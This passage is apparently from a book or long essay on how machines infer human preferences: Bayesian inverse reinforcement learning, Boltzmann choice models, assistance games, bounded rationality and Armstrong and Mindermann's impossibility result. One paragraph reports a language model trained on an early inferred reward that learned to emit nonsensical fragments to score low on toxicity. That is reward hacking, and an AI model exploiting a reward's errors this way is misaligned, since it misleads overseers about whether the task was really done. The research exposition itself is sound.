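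A machine that has seen only a few choices can assign probabilities to several reward functions and update them with Bayes' rule, and it should do this rather than settle on one function. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced this approach in 2007. Suppose there are two hypotheses about Omar, "coffee is better by 1" and "tea is better by 1", each with a probability of one half, and β is 1. Under the coffee hypothesis he takes coffee with probability e / (e + 1), which is 0.73. Under the tea hypothesis the probability is 0.27. After one cup of coffee, the machine should therefore put 0.73 on the coffee hypothesis, and after three cups 0.95. A cup of tea on the fourth day lowers it to 0.88.

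The value of β controls how fast this happens. At β = 0.5, three coffees raise the probability that Omar prefers coffee to only 0.82, because a careless person's choices are weaker evidence. The machine also can't infer a preference that isn't among its hypotheses. If Omar likes coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, and the machine only ever sees him in the morning, the probability it assigns to his preferring coffee will approach 1.

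### Beliefs and desires together

So far Omar has known where everything is. People often act on incomplete or wrong beliefs, and then the same action can have very different explanations. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether a machine could infer beliefs and desires at once, and whether its answers matched people's.

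Participants watched a triangle, representing a hungry student, move around a simple map. Three food trucks sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, but the campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. In one scenario, the student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most, even though the Mexican truck never appeared on the screen, and Lebanese least. They also judged that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot.

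The detour is worthwhile only if the chance the student gave to finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by how much more he would enjoy Mexican food than Korean, exceeds the effort of the walk. Suppose the effort counts as 1. If Mexican is better by 2, he must have thought the chance was above one half. If it is better by 10, he need only have thought it was above one in ten. So an observer can't infer how much he wants Mexican food without assuming something about how likely he thought the truck was to be there. Baker and colleagues' model evaluates all the combinations of belief and desire. It assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally, counts each step as a small loss, and chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule. It then applies Bayes' rule to find which beliefs and desires best explain his path.

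They compared it with three simpler models. In one, the student always knows where every truck is. In another, walking takes him no effort. The third has no theory of minds and predicts people's ratings from cues such as whether the triangle is moving towards a truck. In a second experiment, participants knew the agent's preferences but couldn't see the food carts, and inferred the carts' locations from how he searched. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's average judgements, across 73 scenarios in the first experiment and 19 in the second.

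| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing one part of the theory also worsens inferences about the other parts. A model that doesn't allow for false beliefs gets the chooser's beliefs wrong, and it also infers desires less accurately because it can't explain why someone would walk to a truck that isn't there. The cue model matched people's belief judgements about as well as the full model, but it needed ten weights fitted to the first experiment and another 48 for the second, and it did poorly on everything else.

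These results have limits. Baker and colleagues chose β to fit the participants' answers and excluded five scenarios in which the triangle moved as no rational agent would. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, and the model matched participants' answers about desires almost entirely by telling the types apart. As in Jern and colleagues' experiments, the chooser had no real desires, so the results show only that this theory of choice is close to the one people use when they watch someone walk around.

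### Mindreading as inverse reinforcement learning

In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, Jara-Ettinger (2019) proposed that human mindreading in general works this way. Someone's beliefs correspond to a model of the world, their desires to a reward function, and their intentions to a policy. To predict what a person will do, you run the planner forward with the beliefs and desires you think they have. To find out what they believe and want, you invert the planner. Suppose a friend doesn't turn up for coffee. You might think that she got distracted, lost track of time or mistook the date. Then you remember that the café has another branch next to her office, and realize that she has probably been waiting there. Each explanation is a different set of inputs to the planner, and you consider several because more than one would explain her absence.

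Running a planner on another person's beliefs and desires counts as using a theory if the planner is a description of how people choose. This is so even though it sounds like what a simulationist recommends, and Jara-Ettinger describes prediction as "simulating" a reinforcement learning model. The machine's designers have specified that people weigh rewards against costs and make mistakes at a certain rate, and the machine computes what follows, as a weather program computes a storm. The machine's own decisions may come from a different process. An engineer can therefore lower β in the planner, or add forgetting to it, and the machine will predict a more careless or forgetful Omar without becoming so itself. If the machine instead fed Omar's situation into the planner it uses for its own decisions, that would be simulation by reuse, even if every equation were the same.

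Jara-Ettinger also lists ways in which current models fall short of human mindreading. One is that they typically represent a belief as a probability for every possible state of the world. People don't need to do this. If Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits the drink out, you infer that she didn't know the cup held leftover wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests assuming that other people share one's own picture of the world and recording only the differences that matter. This is close to Gordon's shared set of facts with exceptions, but a theory-based model can use it just as well.

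Desires are harder to model. Somebody may like coffee only after eating, or like coffee with sugar but neither on its own. A list that assigns a number to each state can't show how such desires combine or what they would mean in a new place. A person buying a coffee might also want the drink, a friend's company or a break before a meeting, and the purchase doesn't show how many of these desires motivated it. Jara-Ettinger therefore concludes that a machine needs prior knowledge of what people generally find rewarding. Someone using a theory to understand the stranger at the restaurant table needs the same knowledge.

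### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) raise two objections to inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that the robot should not adopt the person's preferences as its own. If it learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, its goal should be to help them get coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The second is that the method treats the person as going about their business while the robot watches. A person who wanted the robot to learn might instead show it where the spare beans are, or explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

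"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows those preferences. Most researchers now call this an assistance game. The robot doesn't need a separate instruction to learn or ask questions, because finding out what the human wants earns it more reward. The human benefits from teaching it for the same reason.

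Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why ordinary behaviour can be a poor way to teach a robot what a person wants. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot doesn't initially know it. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

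Let θ be 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot doing inverse reinforcement learning would then conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5, take the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human made one of each instead, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50, so the human would give up 0.02 at the start and gain 4.1 later. With this robot, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, while someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

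They also tested teaching on a grid where different places carry different rewards. The usual expert demonstration goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little about the others. An instructive demonstration visits all the good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that saw instructive demonstrations made better choices afterwards, and they did best when they expected the teacher to be fairly reliable rather than random or perfect. These teachers were computed policies, though, and real people may not teach so neatly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot does worse when it mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching than when it takes a teacher's actions at face value, so designers who are unsure are safer assuming that the person isn't teaching.

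For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they had in mind. The assistant keeps updating its estimate of which block belongs in each place and uses that estimate to plan. If it builds a wall too high and the person knocks off a block or two, it removes the rest of the extra blocks. People needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert.

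Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of the human player to train the assistant. A model that approximates Boltzmann rationality, the standard theory, did badly. It finished 96 percent of a house in five minutes, whereas real players finished 42 percent, and it predicted their individual moves much less accurately than models that imitated recordings of five people. The imitation models, however, built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that plans towards the goal but starts from imitated habits, so their best theory of the chooser included a good deal of simulation. This model built 44 percent of a house in five minutes and predicted moves nearly as well as pure imitation.

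### Inferring values from other values

People care about some outcomes that they never get a chance to act on, however long a machine watches them. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want one either, because a scorpion would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health. He concludes that a machine can infer values from other values, just as it infers them from actions.

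His formula makes the value of an outcome *o* the sum of what it is worth in itself and the difference it makes to other things:

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

The impact on *x* is the expected value of having or not having *x* if *o* happens, minus the same quantity if *o* doesn't happen. Suppose Miriam rates catching flu at −100 and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If the injection itself is worth −2 to her, being vaccinated is worth 4. A machine that knew these values and beliefs could work this out without ever having observed her choose whether to get vaccinated.

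This works well for finding the means to a known end. If you know that Nadia wants warm hands on a winter ridge, you can predict that she would like heated gloves, even if she has never heard of them. But you also have to know the person's beliefs. If Miriam thinks that vaccines are useless, vaccination is worth −2 to her and she will refuse it, however much she dreads the flu.

Inferring ends from means is less secure. De Font-Reaulx says that someone who sees Miriam get a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu. But she may value being vaccinated because her employer requires it or because she is about to visit her grandmother. Inferring values from actions had the same problem of surplus explanations, which now applies to explaining the values themselves. The values at the top, r(*o*), have no further explanation, so a machine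 can't derive them from anything else. Nadia's dislike of wool is one of these values, and the affection some people have for their pet scorpions may be another.

De Font-Reaulx expects the method to be especially useful for unprecedented catastrophes, which a machine can't learn about from past behaviour. He is probably right about catastrophes, because they damage nearly everything people want, so it hardly matters how much weight a person gives to each thing. But most new technologies help with some ends and harm others. A pill that halved the need for sleep would give people more time but take away something many enjoy. To predict who would want it, a machine would need to know how much each person cares about time and sleep, and those weights are the hardest thing for it to learn.

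De Font-Reaulx blames the neglect of this idea on the way researchers represent preferences. A machine that assigns a reward to the state "vaccinated" will wrongly predict that Miriam wants vaccinations for diseases that no longer exist. This is a fair criticism of models with a crude list of states, but the food-truck model already avoids the mistake in a simple case, because it rewards eating and treats the walk around the building only as a means. De Font-Reaulx's contribution is to ask for the same treatment of a whole life, where the chains of means and ends are much longer. Nobody has tested his formula on real people. He also leaves open what a machine should do if someone's value rests on a false belief, as with a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless and would otherwise stop.

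### Language models as choosers

Much of the work applying these methods to language models treats the model as the chooser and tries to infer its preferences. Researchers can often check the result because they trained the model themselves. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) rewarded language models for text that an automatic classifier rated as less toxic. They then tried to recover this reward from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original. They modeled the choice with the Boltzmann rule for two options and kept a probability distribution over reward functions, which they updated in five rounds as they added more pairs.

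They then used the inferred reward to train the original model. With the reward inferred from one round of evidence, the model learned to exploit the reward's errors by producing nonsensical fragments with no toxic words. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real classifier. This is good evidence that they had recovered something close to the true reward. The distribution also narrowed over the five rounds, but this is weaker evidence, since it can narrow as data arrives even when the choice model is wrong. Helpfulness was harder to recover than toxicity. The inferred reward picked out the trained model's answer in only about 73 percent of pairs, and moving to a larger model barely improved this.

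A language model can also do the inferring. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had one write candidate reward functions as code, then kept and revised those that best explained an expert's behaviour in simulated robotics, simple grid worlds and Android phone apps. A person can read and correct the resulting theory of what the expert wants, which is rarely possible when the reward function is a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a language model could also act as a user with a hidden task, and an assistant like ChatGPT would learn by playing assistance games with it. The assistant would then benefit from asking clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the task itself and not on how good each reply looked.

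In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a language model that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They fitted a Boltzmann model with β = 1 to its moves and calculated the value of each position from the language model's internal activity. On positions left out of the fitting, the inferred values predicted 29.2 percent of the moves the language model made without reasoning first and 45.2 percent of those it made after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four possible moves. In three failures they examined, the language model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

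Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures arise because the model doesn't turn the information it has into the right action. The evidence from the walls supports this, since it doesn't depend on the inferred values. The low prediction scores are more ambiguous. The language model may have had stable preferences and acted on them badly, or it may have chosen in a way that a Boltzmann rule with one-step lookahead can't describe.

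## What happens when the theory of the chooser is wrong?

A machine that infers preferences using a theory of choice relies on that theory to identify which actions were mistakes. Boltzmann rationality allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones, such as giving in to temptation, acting on false beliefs and failing to think far enough ahead. A machine whose choice model leaves these out will treat some of them as preferences. Researchers call this mismatch between the assumed choice model and how people really choose "misspecification".

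### A doughnut now or a salad later

Suppose Omar values a reward R that is D hours away at R/(1 + D). Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, and many think it describes people fairly well. For lunch he can have a doughnut, which gives him 4 at once, or a salad, which gives him 6 an hour later because he stays alert at work. At eight in the morning, five hours before he reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 4/6 = 0.67 to him and the salad 6/7 = 0.86, so he plans to have the salad. At the shop door the doughnut is worth 4 and the salad 6/2 = 3, so he buys the doughnut. His preference flips an hour before he arrives, when both are worth 2.

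If a man eats a doughnut for lunch every day, a machine that sees only his lunches and assumes he chooses without bias will infer that he prefers doughnuts. More data will make it more confident. If it then offers to order his lunch at eight in the morning, it will suggest a doughnut, which he will decline.

Ordinary impatience can't explain both choices. Someone who discounts exponentially multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for every hour of delay. Five extra hours reduce the value of the doughnut and the salad by the same proportion, so their ranking never changes. A machine with this model has to treat either Omar's plan or his lunch as a random error.

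### Modelling ignorance and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into the choice model. Its simulated agents look for lunch on a small map with two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. A "naive" agent expects its preferences to stay the same, so it takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A "sophisticated" agent knows it would be tempted, so it takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

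Like the food-truck model, theirs finds the combinations of tastes and beliefs that best explain a walk, but it also varies the strength of discounting and the amount of random error. From the naive agent's walk, it infers that the agent either chooses very erratically or prefers the café to doughnuts, but not by enough to resist doughnuts at close range. If the agent may also have false beliefs, there are further explanations. For example, an agent who ends up in the more distant doughnut shop may not know that the nearer one is open.

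In the most interesting test, the same agent goes out three times, eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random error. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. They showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54 percent also thought it preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is hardly different from an even split, but it suggests that many people don't simply count choices.

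Other participants recognised temptation more clearly when they had more background. One group of 120 knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had already seen it go to the café twice. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Participants without this background wrote their own explanations, and more often suggested that the agent had a false belief or liked one doughnut shop better than the other, which the model also favoured.

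As in the food-truck experiments, there were no real preferences to check the answers against, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement. They also count the undiscounted value of each option as the agent's preference, so Omar counts as preferring the salad. This definition gives priority to what Omar plans at eight in the morning over what he wants at the shop door, and his behaviour alone can't show that this is right.

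### People who don't think far enough ahead

Some mistakes come from poor planning. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) modeled an agent that searches a limited number of possibilities, mostly the ones that look promising, carries out the resulting partial plan and then plans again. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds to this model slips, in which the agent does something it didn't intend, and temporary confusion about the goal. For example, an agent that wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks may stack them as "paer".

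In one experiment, participants watched an agent in a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and keys that worked only once. In one case, the agent used a key on the first of two doors to the red gem without collecting the other keys, and got stuck at the second door. Participants realised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer reach it. The standard Boltzmann model assumes that the agent has worked out the whole maze in advance, so at that moment it gave the red gem a lower probability and gave a higher one to a yellow gem that the agent could reach without any keys.

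Across 16 such scenarios, the bounded planner's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people, the highest correlation of any model tested. It did slightly worse than simpler models when the only mistakes were slips, presumably because it also allowed for bad planning where there was none. But an observer has to allow for bad planning to understand many ordinary failures. For example, a man who has locked himself out probably wants to be indoors, even though he pulled the door shut himself.

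### What a bias can reveal

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, as long as the machine models the bias correctly.

Omar's lunch shows how. Suppose the machine knows that he discounts by 1/(1 + D) and that a doughnut is worth 4 to him, but not what a salad is worth. Call that S. He chose the salad five hours ahead, so S/7 is more than 4/6, and S is more than 4.67. He gave in at the door, so S/2 is less than 4, and S is less than 8. An Omar who never discounted would have planned to have the salad and then had it, and the machine would have learned only that S is more than 4. The lapse tells it that he doesn't like salad enough to resist a doughnut. (This is similar to the way Omar's occasional cups of tea revealed how much he preferred coffee.)

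Chan and colleagues give an example from simulated driving. A driver who plans well ahead merges into a gap between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed, so her merging doesn't reveal how much she cares. A short-sighted driver also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot she tries to overtake by going off the road. The researchers gave a machine four possible reward functions and measured how much its uncertainty fell. It learned almost nothing from the drivers who planned furthest ahead. It learned about as much from the most short-sighted drivers as it would from a single yes-or-no answer, which is enough to cut four possibilities to two.

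They also simulated eight kinds of bias, including optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness, in 20 small random environments. For every kind except loss aversion, there was some strength of bias at which a machine with a correct model of the bias and enough data learned more from the biased agent than from a rational one. They proved that in extreme cases a rational agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its reward function, while some irrational agent's behaviour reveals it completely.

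The machine loses all this if it has the wrong model. When it assumed that a biased agent was Boltzmann-rational, and so prone only to random error, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For instance, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward nearby because it hasn't noticed a larger one further off. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the agent doesn't much care which of the two it gets. In many cases, the machine did better than it had with the Boltzmann model if it knew the right kind of bias, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. However, all of the choosers were simulated, and real people have several biases at once.

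Even the right model of the chooser may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them, however much of it the machine sees. It is also hard to say what "best" means for such a person. In the paper's example, someone considers buying a gym membership, worth −1, then exercising, worth −16, and then getting benefits worth 30. With the same discounting as Omar's, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she buys the membership. But once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Whether the best policy for her includes exercise depends on whether her view before or after buying the membership should count.

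This proof qualifies the earlier work on biased choosers. Evans et al. and Chan et al. included hyperbolic discounting in their models but didn't establish how much a machine can learn in principle from a discounter's behaviour. Their methods still give usable probabilities, but when two reward functions explain the behaviour equally well, their relative probabilities come from the machine's initial assumptions.

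### How wrong can the model be?

No choice model will be perfect. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Designers therefore need to know whether a small error in the model causes a small or a very large error in the inferred preferences.

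Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in a machine's model of a person can lead to either a small or a large error in the preferences it infers. For example, a person might set a heating dial that runs from 0 for cold to 1 for hot. The machine's model of her is right except that it misses her tendency, if she likes the cold, to hugely overrate a tiny sliver of the dial at the hot end. The sliver is so narrow that she almost never chooses a setting in it, so the model's predictions are nearly perfect. But if the machine's only observation falls there, it will infer that she loves heat. They proved that when actions can vary continuously, such a case exists for any set of observations, however small the error in the model.

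The example is contrived, as they point out, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with what the machine sees. Their more hopeful theorem rules out such quirks. Let θ be the unknown numbers in the reward function. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the choice model,

where the error in the choice model measures how far the person's real choice probabilities differ from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations she gets into. Halving that error halves the limit on the squared error in θ.

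The theorem requires that only one value of θ fits the behaviour best. It also requires strong log-concavity, which means roughly that an action that loses its appeal as θ rises never regains it, and *c* measures how strongly this holds. Hong and colleagues found that this natural-sounding condition can fail even in a simple case. On a grid of nine squares, moving up can be the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

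The researchers also tested the idea on data from ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed they were experts would be wrong about where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards one that imitated the players, the machine's estimate of the intended landing site steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the machine only had to infer one number, and the "true" human in the test was a program trained to imitate all ten players.

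*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about which errors in the choice model still let the machine identify exactly which policies are best. If the machine assumes that people always choose what is best, it can't tolerate any errors. Assuming Boltzmann rationality tolerates far more errors, as long as the person takes every action occasionally and, in every situation, takes a best action more often than any other. Omar can therefore mix up coffee and tea in ways that don't fit the formula, and the machine will still find out which he prefers. But at the door of the doughnut shop, if he really prefers the salad, his most likely action is the wrong one, and the guarantee no longer applies.

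To rank all policies correctly, and not only find the best ones, the machine can be wrong only about β, the person's reliability. As with Omar's coffee, an error in β only stretches or shrinks the differences between rewards.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, went on to measure the size of the errors. On their scale from 0 to 1, two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies the same way. They proved that even the slightest mistake about how much someone discounts the future, or about what actions lead to, can result in a distance of 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

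The reason, again, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose the machine assumes that Omar multiplies rewards by 0.91 for each hour of delay, when the right factor is 0.90. One possible reward function gives 91 for entering a café and −100 for leaving it an hour later. With a factor of 0.91, a visit is worth 91 − 91 = 0, so the machine has no evidence against these rewards. With the right factor, a visit is worth 91 − 90 = 1. If both rewards are a thousand times larger, they still cancel out at 0.91, but a visit is worth 1,000 at 0.90. A machine that adopted this larger reward function and then used the right factor would send Omar to the café all day.

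A machine that preferred small, simple reward functions would probably never adopt this one. Skalse and Abate accept that designers could avoid some of the worst cases by limiting which reward functions the machine considers, but the designers would have to be sure that the true one was still among them. Hong and colleagues' first condition has a similar effect because it assumes that a single reward function fits best, which Skalse and Abate say is seldom true. They also object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards, because this puts a weak preference very close to its exact opposite. But their own scale ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts reversing a trivial preference as a serious error.

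The two sets of theorems are compatible and apply to different tasks. If a machine only has to learn where a pilot wants to land, a roughly right choice model will probably be enough, and improving it will help. Chan and colleagues' machine could likewise tolerate being wrong about the strength of a bias, because it had at most 64 reward functions to choose from in those tests. A machine that has to learn everything somebody cares about has no such guarantee.

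### Learning the biases from data

Designers could also let the machine learn people's biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) motivates this with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A machine that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he can write it again.

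The researchers trained a neural network to predict what a person would do given a map and a reward function, so the network is a learned choice model. In one version, they first trained it on 7,000 tasks for which they supplied the person's rewards. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 new tasks until its predictions matched the person's behaviour. In the other version, they supplied no rewards from the person, so they first trained the network to plan perfectly and then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

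The people were again simulated, with 12 combinations of biases and random error. The table shows the reward a planner collected using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum available. A naive discounter gives in to temptation without expecting to, and an overconfident chooser underestimates the risk of accidents.

| Simulated person | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Assumed Boltzmann | Assumed optimal | Exact planner, no network |
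|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| Naive discounter | 91.1 | 87.5 | 74.4 | 86.4 | 96.1 |
| Naive discounter, with random error | 98.5 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident | 82.1 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident, with random error | 79.2 | 86.3 | 84.1 | 7.0 | 8.7 |

When all the methods used the same kind of network, learning the biases did better on average than assuming either standard model. But the network only approximates planning. In the last column, an exact planner that made no allowance for biases replaced the network, and it did better for people who were biased but consistent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. In their full results, however, the exact planner often did badly when the simulated people also made random errors, so the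 case for learning is stronger than their conclusion suggests.

Learning the biases also requires assumptions, since an impossibility theorem rules out learning both biases and rewards from behaviour alone. Both versions assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The second also assumes that people are nearly rational. Without the initial training in perfect planning, the second version's score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 percent, because nothing then distinguished people who pursue what they like from people who pursue what they hate.

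The first version replaces the assumption that people are nearly rational with evidence from thousands of tasks in which the person's goal is already known. Designers could create such tasks by making games that award points. But people may choose differently in games than in daily life, so Omar may plan carefully in a game and still buy the doughnut.

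## Would unlimited data, or a perfect copy of a person, show what that person wants?

Shah and colleagues' machine could learn people's biases only by making extra assumptions, and more data would not have removed the need for them. Even a machine that knew what Omar would do in every possible situation, or had an emulation of him, could predict all his choices without being able to tell from them what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

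### Five explanations of one lunch

Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by a reward function and a planner together. The planner is a choice model that gives one definite action for each situation. It turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of a person's good sense, biases and blunders. A planner *p* and a reward function R explain a policy π if *p*(R) = π. They assume that the machine already has π, so watching the person for longer would give it no new information. It only has to work out which pair is the right one.

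Any reward function will fit. Whichever one you pick, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway, and that is the whole proof. For example, Omar plans at eight in the morning to have a salad and then buys a doughnut at the shop door. All of these pairs explain what he does:

| What Omar wants | How he chooses | What would serve him |
|---|---|---|
| Salad (6) more than a doughnut (4) | Takes what looks best, but gives too much weight to what is near | Getting him the salad |
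| To avoid both, and salad (−6) more than a doughnut (−4) | Takes what looks worst, and gives too much weight to what is near | Keeping him away from salad |
| To do whatever he in fact does (1 for that, 0 for anything else) | Takes what is best | Leaving him alone |
| To do anything except what he in fact does (−1 for that, 0 for anything else) | Takes what is worst | Stopping him |
| Nothing (0 for everything) | Follows a fixed list of actions | Anything at all |

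The Omar who hates both foods always takes the option he values less. At the shop door, a doughnut is worth −4 to him and a salad −6/2 = −3, so he buys the doughnut. At eight, the values are −4/6 = −0.67 and −6/7 = −0.86, so he plans to have the salad. The same is possible for anyone. If you reverse the sign of every reward and also make the planner aim for the lowest value instead of the highest, the person's choices stay the same.

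Moving the coffee machine could show whether Omar was avoiding the stairs, but no change of surroundings can distinguish between the pairs in the table, because they all correctly predict what he will do everywhere. The potential harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if a machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible.

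### Why simple explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple theories, fails to rule out hypotheses like the one that Omar hates lunch, which most people would dismiss as silly. Scientists use the rule to choose among the endless theories that fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of them, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

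The proof starts from the simplest pair that explains the policy, whatever that pair is. A program that outputs this pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output the policy. Once it has the policy, a few more instructions turn it into any of the last three pairs in the table. For instance, the program can define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. Therefore

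K(silly pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + *c*,

where K is the length of the shortest program and *c* is the length of the added instructions. That is a few lines, compared with the enormous program it would take to describe how a human being behaves. The reversed pair needs even less work, because a program for the sensible pair has only to add two minus signs.

This assumes a programming language in which the added instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. One could invent a language that writes the sensible pair as a single 0 and needs a very long program for every other pair. Occam's razor would then lead to the right answer, but only because the inventor already knew it. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The choice of language matters even for the two minus signs. If every extra symbol made an explanation less probable, the machine would slightly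 favour whichever of Omar and his reversed twin had the shorter description in that language.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the result still hold if the measure also counts how long the program takes to run. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the last three pairs, but a machine could then use the fixed list of actions in half of all situations and the made-to-measure rewards in the other half.

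They also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the silly ones, though they don't prove it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy records only what people pay, but a sensible pair must also contain a judgement about how much of each price was a mistake, and similar judgements about every other bias. If this argument is right, Occam's razor favours the silly pairs. Even if it is wrong, the sensible pair may only be about as simple as the silly ones, which would still give the machine no reason to choose it.

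### A perfect copy also copies the mistakes

Simulation has the same problem. A perfect imitation of Omar would supply his policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's machine had from the start. The imitation would buy the doughnut at the shop door, and someone would still have to judge whether that was a mistake.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this point without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is the easy version of the problem, since real machines have neither the table nor the computing power, but he thinks it remains wide open.

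If a machine only has to match a human expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But people will want machines that can design a city or run a company better than any expert, and such a machine has to leave out the expert's mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of the expert reproduces those mistakes without identifying them, so the machine also needs a model of mistakes, which determines everything it does differently from a person. Christiano doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He also doesn't expect a principled account of what the brain is for to help, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which few people want a machine to maximise for them. He accepts that simple models of error work well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another.

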